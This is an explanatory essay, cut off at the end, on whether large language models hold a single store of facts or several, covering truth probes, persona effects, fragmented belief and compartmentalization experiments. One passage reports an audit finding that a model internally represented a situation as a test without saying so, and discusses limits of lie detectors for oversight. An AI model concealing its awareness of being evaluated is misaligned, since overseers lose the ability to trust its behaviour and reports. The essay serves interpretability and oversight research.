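# Do Large Language Models Have One World Model or Many?

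## How a language model holds and uses facts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In an example from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), the model is given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and responds with "Neil Armstrong". Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer factual questions the same way, by predicting the answer as a continuation of the question.

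A language model can answer that the Earth orbits the Sun in an ordinary conversation, and that the Sun orbits the Earth when a user asks it to speak as Aristotle. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) starts from this pair of replies. The only difference between the two cases is some text near the top of the conversation. What, if anything, in the network represents the Earth's motion in both cases? A *world model*, here, is whatever inside a network represents how things are and feeds into its answers about them. A network could contain one world model or several.

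### Weights, activations and layers

The model's *weights*, the numbers set during training and fixed afterward, are the same in both conversations. MIT Technology Review (2026) estimates that printing a model with 200 billion weights, also called parameters, in 14-point type would fill 46 square miles of paper, about enough to cover San Francisco. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network predicts its training text well, without engineers entering any facts into them. Whatever the network has learned about the solar system is stored somewhere in those weights.

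The *activations*, the numbers that the network computes from its weights and the text in front of it, differ between the conversations. A fact can be stored in the weights, where it has no effect until some text triggers its use, and it can be represented in the activations during a particular run. An *instance* of the model is one such run, meaning the weights together with a particular text. All instances share the same weights, so in a trivial sense every model has a single store of facts. The dispute is about how the weights are organised, and whether different texts draw on the same part of them.

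The network splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers* (80 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of computation that contribute to this stream. Multi-layer perceptrons process the information already at a token's position, and attention moves information from one position to another.

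So the word "Aristotle" can affect the answer only through attention, which must carry information from that word towards the position where the answer begins. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

### From predicting text to playing a character

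In *pretraining*, the first phase of training, a network learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. Doing this well takes knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that reads "What is 347 × 28?" followed by the start of a worked solution, which a network can continue correctly only if it has learned long multiplication. Prediction also takes some model of the writer, because a speech by Barack Obama continues differently from a stranger's forum post on the same event. These writers disagree with one another, since the training text includes astronomy textbooks, translations of Aristotle's *On the Heavens* and posts by people who think the Earth is flat, and training rewards the network for predicting all of them.

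Researchers call a network fresh from pretraining a *base model*. It continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions, so one way to get an answer is to present the question as part of a script. Shanahan describes a hidden prefix that introduces a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI agent and includes a couple of sample exchanges. The user's question comes next, which makes an answer the most likely continuation. In *post-training*, developers train the model on many such dialogues, adjusting its weights until its replies are more often helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues argue that the result is still a character in a text, which they call the Assistant, and that post-training mostly refines this character. They are unsure how fully this explains a modern chatbot.

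A *persona* is the character whose words the model produces. The default persona is the Assistant, but a developer can replace it using a *system prompt*, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues gave models the personas of historical figures in three ways. They wrote system prompts describing the figure's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge, supplied up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the figure, and trained models further on 300 answers in character. The persona is one part of the *context*, which is everything the model receives before it answers, including the language and format of the question.

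### Probes, steering and fine-tuning

A model's replies alone cannot settle what it represents. A model that represents modern astronomy while playing Aristotle could produce the same words as one that temporarily represents a stationary Earth. Researchers therefore look at the activations. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) gives the example of "male", where the angle between a text's vector and the concept's direction measures how much of the concept the text contains. To find such a direction, researchers train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on activations. Truth may have a direction too, though Jansma argues that no probe could capture truth in full.

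Sturgeon and colleagues build their *truth direction* from 800 true and 800 false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", taken from a collection that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark assembled. They run each statement through the model and record the residual stream at a chosen layer on the final token, when the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.3 70B, this gives a vector x of 8,192 numbers for each statement. They then fit a logistic regression, which looks for coefficients w and an offset b such that the score s = w·x + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. The vector w is the truth direction, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability that the statement is true.

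With 8,192 numbers per statement and only 1,600 statements, some direction will almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random. Success on the training statements is therefore no evidence that the probe works. A penalty on large coefficients helps, but the probe should also be tested on statements not used to fit it, preferably about other subjects. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing. The probe of Sturgeon and colleagues reached 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama and 0.99 at layer 24 of a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, even though they trained it on bare sentences and tested it on sentences inside a chat. The choice of layer matters a good deal, since the same test gave chance results at layers 24 to 30 of Llama.

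Even a probe that passes may not measure anything like belief. It might instead track how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to occur in text, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. In ordinary examples, both go along with truth. An accurate probe also doesn't show that the network uses the signal when it produces an answer. Researchers have to intervene in the network to test that.

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations during a run to change its output. In 2024 Anthropic found activations inside Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. According to MIT Technology Review, when its researchers increased these activations, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every reply and even identified itself as the bridge. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied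 the same vectors while models filled in questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. They found that the directions that change the questionnaire answers are largely separate from those that change behavior in the tasks.

*Fine-tuning* trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It changes the weights, so it can affect any later conversation, whereas a system prompt or a steering vector has an effect only while it is present.

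### One store or several

One view is that the network has a single store of facts and uses it in every context. On this view, when the model plays Aristotle, some of its layers still compute that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the persona only filters the output. The model is then roughly like a novelist. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. One explanation is that the author knows this is false and wants the character to be wrong.

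A language model might be expected to store each fact only once, because it has a limited number of weights and learning the Earth's orbit once takes less capacity than learning it again for the Assistant, for each historical figure and for each language. There is also evidence of sharing. Marks and colleagues report that tools for breaking a base model's activations down into concepts typically still work after post-training, and that internal features which respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human writing make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers inject them. But this evidence is about concepts and character traits. Two personas could share the concepts "Earth", "Sun" and "orbit" while one treats "the Earth orbits the Sun" as true and the other treats it as false.

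In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase and colleagues (2021) made an early case for attributing beliefs to a model as a whole. They tested models for properties a believer should have, such as whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it.

The rival view is that the context selects among partly separate representations. Asking the model to speak as Aristotle would then change what it computes about the Earth, as well as what it outputs. Andreas (2022) built a small example in *Language Models as Agent Models* by training a small network on 10,000 generated articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. Some contributors believed a set of propositions A, some believed a different set B, and some believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article contained ten propositions and had a single contributor, who was not identified.

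The network learned to distinguish the types of author. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the remaining 36% only with the contributor who believes everything. A linear probe on the activations halfway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. It is unclear what, if anything, this network believes about a proposition on which its authors differ. Andreas likewise argues, in reply to Hase and colleagues, that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote a large model's training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. In his view, beliefs exist only for the individual agents that the model represents in context.

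The argument from many viewpoints has some force. To continue a medieval treatise on the heavenly spheres, a network has to predict what the author would write next, and the modern account of orbits is little help. But the miniature encyclopedia overstates the point, because nothing in it settles whether A or B is right, and working that out would not have improved the network's predictions. In real text, most writers agree on most facts, and a network that represents the true orbits can use them to predict eclipse reports, calendars and accounts of space missions, which it would otherwise have to learn piecemeal. Disagreement among authors is therefore a reason to expect separate representations mainly where people dispute something.

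Representations might also divide in ways unrelated to personas. According to MIT Technology Review, Anthropic's researchers found that one part of Claude supplies the fact that bananas are yellow and another supplies the fact that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book with praise for pizza on one page and for pasta on another, and it makes little sense to ask which food the book really prefers.

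Measurements on large models have given mixed results. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a historical figure left its internal representation of truth largely unchanged. But Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found that probe readings in four model families shifted when the models spoke as a scholar of 1500.

The answer matters to people who test and oversee AI systems, because what a model outputs can differ from what it represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its replies did not mention it. If a model uses one store of facts in every context, an overseer who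 learns what it represents as true in one conversation has learned something about all the others, and a correction should hold everywhere. If context selects what the model treats as true, findings from the default assistant may not apply to the same model under a different system prompt, and a falsehood that training has removed in one setting may survive in another. Overseers can't yet check what a model represents as true with much confidence, even within a single conversation. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) evaluated four lie detectors and concluded that current ones cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

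## What would make it one world model or several

Suppose a network learns from English news stories that a company has a new chief executive. Saying that it has one world model could mean that it can also use this fact when a user asks in Portuguese. It could mean that the network represents the fact as true in the same way it represents a correct sum as true, or that it still does so when playing a character who died before the company existed. Or it could mean that everything the network says about the company is consistent with a single degree of confidence. A network might satisfy some of these claims and fail others, so each needs its own definition and test.

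### Four claims

*Shared storage* means that a fact the model learns in one format is available in every other format it can handle. Formats include languages, wordings, kinds of document and directions of questioning (asking for a company's executive or for an executive's company). To test this, researchers can teach a model an invented fact in English and ask about it in Portuguese. A wrong answer counts against shared storage only if the model can answer similar Portuguese questions about other facts, because otherwise its Portuguese may be poor.

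*A shared truth signal* is a single feature of the activations that, read in the same way for every subject, separates the statements the network treats as true from those it treats as false. A probe that works on statements about cities but does no better than chance on statements about numbers would be evidence against a shared signal, provided that another probe, fitted to numbers, does well at the same layer. If the second probe also failed, the layer might contain nothing about numbers.

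*Independence from role* means that the probe's truth score for a statement is about the same whichever persona the model speaks as. Suppose the score for "the Earth orbits the Sun" falls when the model plays Aristotle. That is evidence against independence if "Athens is in Greece", on which Aristotle and the Assistant agree, keeps its high score. If both scores fall, the persona may only have disturbed the probe.

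*Coherent behaviour* means that a single assignment of probabilities to propositions, obeying the laws of probability, explains all of the model's answers, advice and actions, given its goal in each case. Answers that vary don't rule this out, because a middling probability could produce them, but two stable, confident and incompatible patterns of behaviour would. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) describes a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but, when working with a police artist, confidently produces a fat, beardless face. Uncertainty wouldn't explain this, because an unsure witness would hesitate both times.

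A model that treats a fact differently in two tasks may not hold two attitudes to it. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, gave models 1,709 observations that conflict with general facts, such as a young amphibian living on land. When they asked for the best explanation, Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, chose a special circumstance that left the general fact intact in 83% of cases. When they asked which of two statements to revise, it kept the general fact in only 7%. In the revision task, however, the general fact plainly contradicts the observation, while the other statement is an odd denial such as "There are no extraordinary near-Earth asteroids", so the model may simply have picked the statement that clashed more obviously with the observation.

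Some of the four claims can be true of a network while others are false. A network that stored every fact twice, once per language, would behave coherently as long as the copies agreed, and the duplication would show only when someone corrected one of them. A network could have one truth direction for all subjects, with each statement's position along it depending on the persona. Or its internal truth signal could stay the same under every persona while its answers changed to fit the role. Independence from role does require some truth signal, but it could be a different one for each subject.

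### Standards for a belief representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a signal inside a network works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the readings are right on matters where the model ought to know the answer. This is a standard because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can test it only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences,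 which shows that the probes hadn't found truth. Accuracy is therefore necessary for a shared truth signal but only weak evidence of one.

*Coherence* means that the readings respect logic and survive rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers: nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. The standard bears on coherent behaviour, although it applies to readings inside the network and the behavioural claim applies to what the network does. Many properties other than truth pass it. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is "believed by most Westerners". (Strictly, that one can fail, since most people may believe A and most may believe B without most believing both. On ordinary facts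 the failure would rarely show.)

*Uniformity* is close to the claim that a model has one truth signal shared across subjects. It requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, and a direction that flips between subjects counts as two methods. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they include this standard partly for the convenience of researchers, who want to discover what a model believes about matters on which they could not train a probe. With better tools, a more complicated scheme could also count as uniform. So if a single direction in activation space fails to cover every subject, the model may still have a uniform representation that a linear probe is too simple to decode.

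*Use* means that the network relies on the representation when it produces an output, which researchers can test by steering. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model advises someone going out in the rain, and a researcher pushes its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was relying on the representation. The test is generally harder to score than this, because true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, but the two say different things. Use matters because a signal could be the same across all subjects and personas and still have no effect on any answer.

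None of these four standards tests whether a representation stays the same when the model changes persona. A representation could meet all four when the model speaks as the Assistant, yet encode the opposite view of the solar system when the model speaks as Aristotle. Herrmann and Levinstein limit their standards to belief at a single time and leave open how a model's beliefs should fit together over a conversation. The standards also don't address how the network learned a fact. Testing for independence from role therefore requires varying the persona, and testing for shared storage requires training experiments.

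### Fragmented belief in people

The philosopher David Lewis used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Since "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees, these beliefs could not all be true. His 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators* explains how he could hold all three by dividing his beliefs into overlapping fragments, each active in different situations. One fragment contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. On Lewis's account, something is true according to the whole system if it is true according to at least one fragment. Each of the three beliefs was therefore true according to his system, but their conjunction was not, because no fragment contained all three. Once Lewis put the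 three beliefs together, the fragments merged, and he came to think that the street and the railway both run northeast–southwest.

*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) argues that crediting Lewis with a single, inconsistent set of beliefs doesn't fit his behaviour. Someone with one impossible map of Princeton might be expected to give up or choose directions at random. Egan imagines Lewis, when asked for north, pointing confidently one way on Nassau Street and another way on the train. Each response makes sense on a consistent map. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's image of belief as an atlas, in which a person uses different pages at different times.

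*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes Robert Stalnaker, another early proponent, who held that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which shows in different kinds of situation. Egan retells Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player who gives terrible advice about chess. The player can play well and advise badly in the same room at the same time, so fragments may be tied to tasks as well as places. Elga and Rayo represent the idea with an *access table*, in which each row pairs a condition, such as "helping to draw a sketch", with the information available to the person in that condition. The table distinguishes their witness from one with the opposite habits, whereas "confused about the beard" describes both equally well.

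None of these people has two minds, and their condition is ordinary. A driver in New Brunswick doesn't need the street plan of Baltimore, and since attention is limited, it is better to leave that plan inactive. New evidence also often updates some fragments and misses others. Egan adds that division can be useful when a person can't help forming some beliefs unreliably. Keeping those beliefs apart from the rest limits how far they spread by inference and how many of the person's actions they misdirect.

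Norby raises a serious objection in *Against fragmentation*. He argues that fragmentationists explain an "active" fragment only as one that is guiding behaviour, so their theory amounts to saying that people act as if something is true when they are disposed to act as if it is true. Norby thinks psychology already has a better explanation, which is that cues trigger memories. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when given the letters "Sal". Egan admits that with enough fragments a theorist can fit any behaviour. Elga and Rayo respond by keeping the rows of the access table few and broad, and they make no claim about the underlying mechanism. That protects their theory, but an access table for a language model would then not show whether the network has one store of facts or several.

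### Whether the argument carries over to a network

Norby's objection is weaker for a network than for a person, because researchers don't have to identify fragments from behaviour alone. They can change a fact in one context, check whether it changes in another, and see which activations are involved each time.

The reasons for fragmentation carry over to language models less evenly. Attention is a poor analogy because a standard network uses every weight in every run, rather than consulting one part at a time like a person leafing through an atlas, although a stored fact still needs the right text to trigger it. Patchy learning is more plausible, since each training step adjusts the weights to improve predictions on particular passages without checking the result against what the network does elsewhere. Quarantine would have a different purpose. People isolate doubtful beliefs to avoid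 acting on errors, whereas keeping conflicting claims apart helps a network predict writers who disagree.

People and language models also repair contradictions differently. Once Lewis noticed the contradiction, he was rid of it for good. Elga and Rayo, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, argue that rationality requires ordinary people to often think in ways that unify their states of mind. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can do something similar by bringing two conflicting facts into the same text. But this doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts with the same division.

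Some failures that look like fragmentation are failures of processing. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses a simple machine, invented by Stalnaker, with two components that each determine whether one of two input numbers is odd or even. Together, the components have enough information to settle whether the sum is even, but the machine can't act on that information until someone adds a third component to combine the results. Similarly, a network may store two facts correctly and still fail to draw the conclusion because it has no suitable computation for joining them, so a missed inference is poor evidence that the facts are in separate stores.

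Inconsistent answers in different contexts don't by themselves show that a network contains more than one believer, because they don't show that about people either. They also don't show that the network contains exactly one. Egan leaves open how fragmented a single subject can be before it makes more sense to speak of several agents taking turns with one body. A common body and a continuous life favour counting a person as one subject, but two separate conversations with a model have neither.

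### A bilingual, a novelist and an actor

A person can fail to produce a fact without lacking it. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack goes blank when someone asks who lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. Similarly, a bilingual person might recall a childhood neighbour's name when asked in Portuguese but not in English. We could check by offering the name in English and seeing whether the person recognises it. With a language model, the check also needs wrong names, since a model that agrees with every suggestion would otherwise pass.

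If the bilingual then finds the name by silently translating the question into Portuguese, there is one record of the name but no direct route to it from English. The failure in English therefore refutes shared storage as defined above, which is a claim about availability, but it doesn't show that there are two records. A better test for two records is to change one, for example by telling the bilingual in English that the neighbour has taken a new surname, and then to ask for the surname in Portuguese. If the person gives the old name in Portuguese but can still give the new one in English, they are using different information in each language.

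A novelist can work out what a flat-earther would say about a lunar eclipse without believing it. It is harder to tell whether a network is representing someone's belief or sharing it. When a writer is well informed, the network's estimate of what the writer accepts matches the truth, so researchers need to test statements where the two differ and see which one the network's internal signal follows. The novelist also acts on their own beliefs outside the novel, such as by booking flights on the assumption that the Earth is round, whereas even a language model's plain answers are given as a character, the Assistant. The comparison holds only if some signal keeps following the truth while the character's opinions change, and the network relies on that signal for something.

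An actor goes further than a novelist by behaving as if the false thing were true. In Norby's everyday example, you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I don't correct you, and I talk as if it were. If believing something only required acting on it in some circumstances, I would believe that the tooth is gold. Norby takes this to show that fragmentationists can't tell belief from going along with a claim. The obvious remedy is to look at a wider range of situations, because a belief also affects behaviour where the pretence doesn't apply. For example, an actor playing a fearless king will still leave if the theatre catches fire.

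The equivalent test for a model playing Aristotle would be a task that depends on the Earth's motion but isn't part of the performance, such as repairing a program that computes the position of Mars. If the model uses modern orbits, it was performing when it said that the Sun goes round the Earth. The test fails if the role governs nearly everything the model does. There may also be no clear answer, as with people who sincerely assert that all races are equally intelligent but often act otherwise. Schwitzgebel (2008) concludes that it is not quite right to say that they believe it or that they don't.

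### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some people think that all of this misuses the word "belief". Shanahan argues that a bare language model only predicts sequences and so doesn't really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and it produced creatures that track the truth about predators and food because doing so helped them reproduce. Training a network to predict text could likewise produce one that tracks the truth.

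Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a better objection, which applies even to a network with an accurate world model. Belief differs from other mental states in that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. After pretraining alone, a network's internal states serve only to predict the training text. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted that text better, nothing would be wrong with the picture. So these states are not beliefs, no matter how much of the world they represent.

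The same paper then limits the objection to such base models. When developers reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of the internal states' function, and on this view the states can become beliefs. The original version of this reply relies on human raters, and I find it only partly convincing because raters reward what looks true to them.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that such training makes models better at producing answers that users want to hear. Rewards from mathematics and programming tasks are tied more closely to correctness because a computer can check the answers, but these tasks cover only a small part of a model's output about the world.

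The objection also makes belief depend on a network's history. Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one was trained for truthfulness and the other came about by accident. On this view, one might have beliefs and the other none, although every probe, intervention and conversation would give the same result for both. That may be the right account of the ordinary word "belief", but the difference doesn't matter for predicting or overseeing a model. The best argument for speaking of beliefs is practical. If a network does well because it tracks the truth and relies on the result, knowing what it believes helps to predict what it will do in new cases. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the word would be of little use if no representation came close to their standards.

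A working definition of belief has to be neither too easy nor too hard to satisfy. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) offers two definitions. Under the weaker one, a model believes a proposition if it assigns it high confidence relative to the alternatives. The stronger one also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. The weaker definition would count an actor's lines as beliefs. No one meets the stronger one, including Lewis, whose beliefs about Nassau Street were inconsistent.

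From here on, a model *believes* a proposition across a range of contexts if, in all of them, it favours the proposition over the alternatives however the question is worded, and relies on it in tasks that don't ask about it. By this definition, an actor's lines don't count as beliefs if the range includes contexts offstage. The model doesn't have to be conscious or to have been trained for truth, and the definition leaves open whether a belief belongs to the weights, the instance or the persona. Since beliefs are relative to a range, a model can believe one thing across all its conversations or different things across different sets of them.

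The table compares the two pictures from the previous section on each of the four claims. A real network could match one column in some rows and the other in the rest.

| Claim | One store, with the persona as a filter on the output | Several representations, with context selecting among them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | A fact taught in English is available in Portuguese | Some facts stay tied to the format in which the network learned them |
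| Shared truth signal | One probe works across subjects | No firm prediction: contexts could share a signal and differ in what it marks as true |
| Independence from role | "The Earth orbits the Sun" keeps its high score when the model plays Aristotle | That score falls, while "Athens is in Greece" keeps its high score |
| Coherent behaviour | One set of probabilities explains all answers, after allowing for the role | Each context has its own stable set of probabilities, and the sets conflict |

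## Whether a fact learned in one format is available in another

The cleanest tests of whether formats share storage come from researchers who write the training data themselves. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained networks on the same text in several forms and checked whether what the networks learned in one form carried over to the others. They use *compartmentalization* to mean learning the same content separately for each form in which it appears.

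### The same text in eight disguises

Howe and Wingate start with a vocabulary of V = 16,384 tokens and copy it c times. Token t in copy j gets the number jV + t, counting copies from zero. If "apple" is token 500 in the original, it is token 16,884 in the next copy and 33,268 in the one after. They train a network on ordinary web text, with an equal share encoded in each copy's tokens. Whatever the network learns about grammar or apples from one copy is true in all of them. But the network starts with unrelated random vectors for tokens 500 and 16,884, and nothing in its training labels them as the same word.

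A network that learned how its vocabularies correspond would learn about as fast as one with a single vocabulary. Howe and Wingate measured how far their networks fell short by counting the training steps needed to reach a given prediction error and dividing by the number a single-vocabulary network needs. For a network with 41.9 million parameters and eight vocabularies, the ratio was 5.0 at one level of error. The ratio should be about 8 for a network that learns each vocabulary from scratch, using only that vocabulary's eighth of the text, so this network may have shared a little of what it learned between vocabularies.

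Even after longer training, on about 131 billion tokens, networks with more vocabularies still made larger errors, at sizes from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. Howe and Wingate attribute this to duplicate knowledge taking up weights, which leaves less capacity for learning. To test this, they mixed English text with either Russian or random tokens. The Russian text hindered the learning of English, but the random tokens, which contain nothing to learn, did not.

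Training can reach a better solution, however. When Howe and Wingate gave all copies of a token the same starting vector and let the copies change independently, the network learned as fast as one with a single vocabulary and lost no capacity. They also took a finished single-vocabulary network, duplicated its vocabulary and resumed training. The error jumped, then returned to its old course within 2% of the original number of steps. These networks can therefore store things once and share them across vocabularies, but training from a random start doesn't find that solution. Real languages may offer a better start than these copied vocabularies, because they share names, numerals and pieces of words.

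### Why translations mostly didn't help

An obvious remedy is to train the network on translations. Howe and Wingate replaced part of the training text with passages that appear twice, in two different disguises. The networks soon predicted the second half of each pair almost perfectly, but for most values of c they got no better at ordinary text. With two disguises and about a billion parameters, the error rose slightly as the share of pairs grew. With eight disguises the pairs helped, though networks of that size improved only once pairs made up half of the training text.

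The likely reason is that a network can translate these pairs with a lookup table that, for example, converts token 500 to token 16,884. The table connects the labels but doesn't change what the network has learned about how sentences continue. Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation for why more disguises help. One guess is that two disguises need only two lookup tables, one for each direction, whereas eight need 56, so a common code becomes simpler. A more forceful remedy also worked better with more disguises. When Howe and Wingate rewarded a network for having similar activations whenever it read the same passage in two disguises, it recovered more than 80% of the lost performance with six or eight disguises, 26% with four and none with two.

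### The same people as biographies and as questions

Another experiment by Howe and Wingate is closer to how people use language models. They invented 15,000 people and wrote each person's birthplace, employer and other details both as a short biography and as separate questions with answers. They chose that number so that a network of 35 million parameters could barely hold all the facts. Then they tested how often the network could supply a missing detail in a biography.

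| Training text | Recall in biographies | Recall in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% | – |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% | nearly 100% |
| Both formats, shared vocabulary | 18.8% | nearly 100% |

The separate vocabularies serve as a baseline for no sharing, since knowledge then crossed from one format to the other about 0% of the time. Recall fell from 83.8% to 51.5% because one network had to fit two unconnected sets of facts. With a shared vocabulary, any pooling of the two formats should have raised recall above 51.5%. Instead it dropped to 18.8%, in a network that answered almost every question about the same people. The two formats were therefore competing for the same weights, and training favored the questions, which are less ambiguous. Part of the difference may come from the extra weights that a second vocabulary adds, but they can't explain why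 a single network gives an employer's name reliably in answer to a question and only a fifth of the time in a biography.

These results all come from small models, most of them far below a billion parameters, and Howe and Wingate acknowledge that the problem may disappear with scale. They also trained networks of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. Sharing one vocabulary between the languages gave little advantage over using separate ones, but this is weak evidence because the larger networks were trained on too little text.

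### What large models can complete but not answer

Large models show a milder version of the same mismatch. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model stores a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about what comes next. To test whether it can recall the fact, they asked four differently worded questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is in one direction and "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is in the other.

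OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately, and still failed to recall 11% to 12% with *thinking*, or writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer.

The comparison is somewhat lopsided because a model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but as recalling it only if it answers all four questions correctly most of the time. Random slips alone would therefore produce a gap, but not the pattern of errors that Calderon and colleagues found. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, but recalled only 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts, respectively. Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. One of the two storage tests also asks a question,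 placed after the original passage, so the question format is not the obstacle either. In the recall test, the model lacks that passage and its hundred or so words of cues.

Increasing a model's size improves storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the share of facts that a model failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, a growing share of the remaining errors came from facts that the model stored but couldn't recall.

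### Facts in reverse

The difference between the two Oasis questions is an example of the *reversal curse*, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named in 2023. They found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail when the question starts from B. The name is a little loose, because "B is A" doesn't always follow. Every spaniel is a dog, but not every dog is a spaniel. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse for a relation R with a proper inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of". A model has the curse if it learns that A bears R to B but can't produce A when given B and the inverse relation.

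Ordinary training does not push a network to learn the inverse of a fact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer whose relevant weights form a table. One block of the table maps A to B, and another maps B to A. Training on forward facts fills the first block and leaves the other at zero, so the right answer to a reverse question gets the same score as every wrong one.

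Some training methods do fix the behaviour, for instance by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the network fill them in, but the network may still store the fact twice. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two such methods and found that they worked only when training explicitly made the network predict A. Distances between activations and probe results suggested that the networks stored the two directions as separate entries, even though they answered correctly in both. This is the clearest sign of double storage outside Howe and Wingate's disguises.

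The reversal curse is only a moderate handicap in larger models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when Calderon and colleagues asked in the direct order and 74% in reverse, and thinking cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. The multiple-choice result doesn't quite support this. When a question about the Boardwalk club lists "Oasis" as an option, a model can recall the club from the band's name and confirm the match, even if it can't recall the band from the club. Thinking could work the same way, if the model lists bands from Manchester and checks each one. The result therefore shows that the fact is stored, but not whether it is stored in both directions.

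### Facts known in one language

Different languages are naturally occurring formats for the same facts. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tested 7-billion-parameter models on completing factual sentences in 13 languages. On average, the models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one.

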